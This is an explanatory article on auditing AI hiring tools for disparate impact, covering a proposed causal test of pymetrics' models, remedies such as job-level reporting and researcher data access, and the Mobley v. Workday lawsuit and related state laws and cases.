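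To find a cause, someone has to change one part of the system and keep the rest the same. This would be unusually easy with pymetrics, because its models always give the same score to the same game data. The company could train a second model on a different set of 50 employees, then run both models on the same applicants' stored data. If the gap disappeared, the choice of employees had caused it. If it remained, the company could replace one game at a time or move the cut-off. To find out whether the groups really differed in a relevant trait, an employer would also have to hire some applicants the tool had rejected and see how well they worked.

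Such an experiment could also reveal an equally effective model with less disparate impact, and that finding could decide a disparate-impact case. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether such a model existed because they had not seen which other models pymetrics could have built.

### Comparing the remedies

Publishing results for each job would be the easiest improvement, since the vendor already knows which job each person applied for. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require it, whereas New York lets auditors pool employers' data. Employers could use job-level results to see which jobs to investigate, but the results would not show the cause, and small employers would still have too few applicants to draw reliable conclusions.

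With access to vendors' data, independent researchers could learn more, including whether the same people fail everywhere. That access currently depends on a vendor's goodwill. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data or even asking applicants about race. They suggest a law similar to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to give researchers access. Such a law would also need to protect applicants' privacy.

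A court can order a company to hand over evidence, but lawsuits are slow and expensive, as the best-known American case about a hiring tool shows.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system, got none of them, and received some rejections within hours. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. Workday denies this. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

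One person's hundred rejections can't show whether the software was biased, even though they would be unusual if chance alone were responsible. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers made about 27 million offers in 2024 from 356 million applications, or one for every 13. If every application had that chance, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But applicants differ in qualifications and in the jobs they choose, so their chances differ too.

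The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective action over age discrimination. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that evidence common to the whole group could show whether the system had a disparate impact, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

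In a January order in *Mobley v. Workday*, Lin (2026) questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to invest the resources needed to finish gathering evidence. In June she refused to dismiss the claims brought under California law, according to the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she also refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on age claims.

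The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to bring a class action that would also cover race, sex and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

- For most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or ranked them.
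- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and would not give an opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

These are one side's claims, and the court has not decided whether Workday's tools are biased. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. If the judge breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, which few could afford.

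Some states are making such cases easier to bring. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying they relied on an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but a good audit does not guarantee protection. Mills also describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a California case filed in January 2026 under consumer-reporting law. The applicants complain that Eightfold scored them without adequate disclosure, so they may be able to win without proving that the scores were biased.

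Workday's point about the 112 employers is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail whether or not an employer uses AI. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each employer before and after it turned on a feature, with employers that never used the feature as a control. If the gap between the two groups widened only at employers that used the feature, the feature would be the likely cause. But this test requires applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the evidence.
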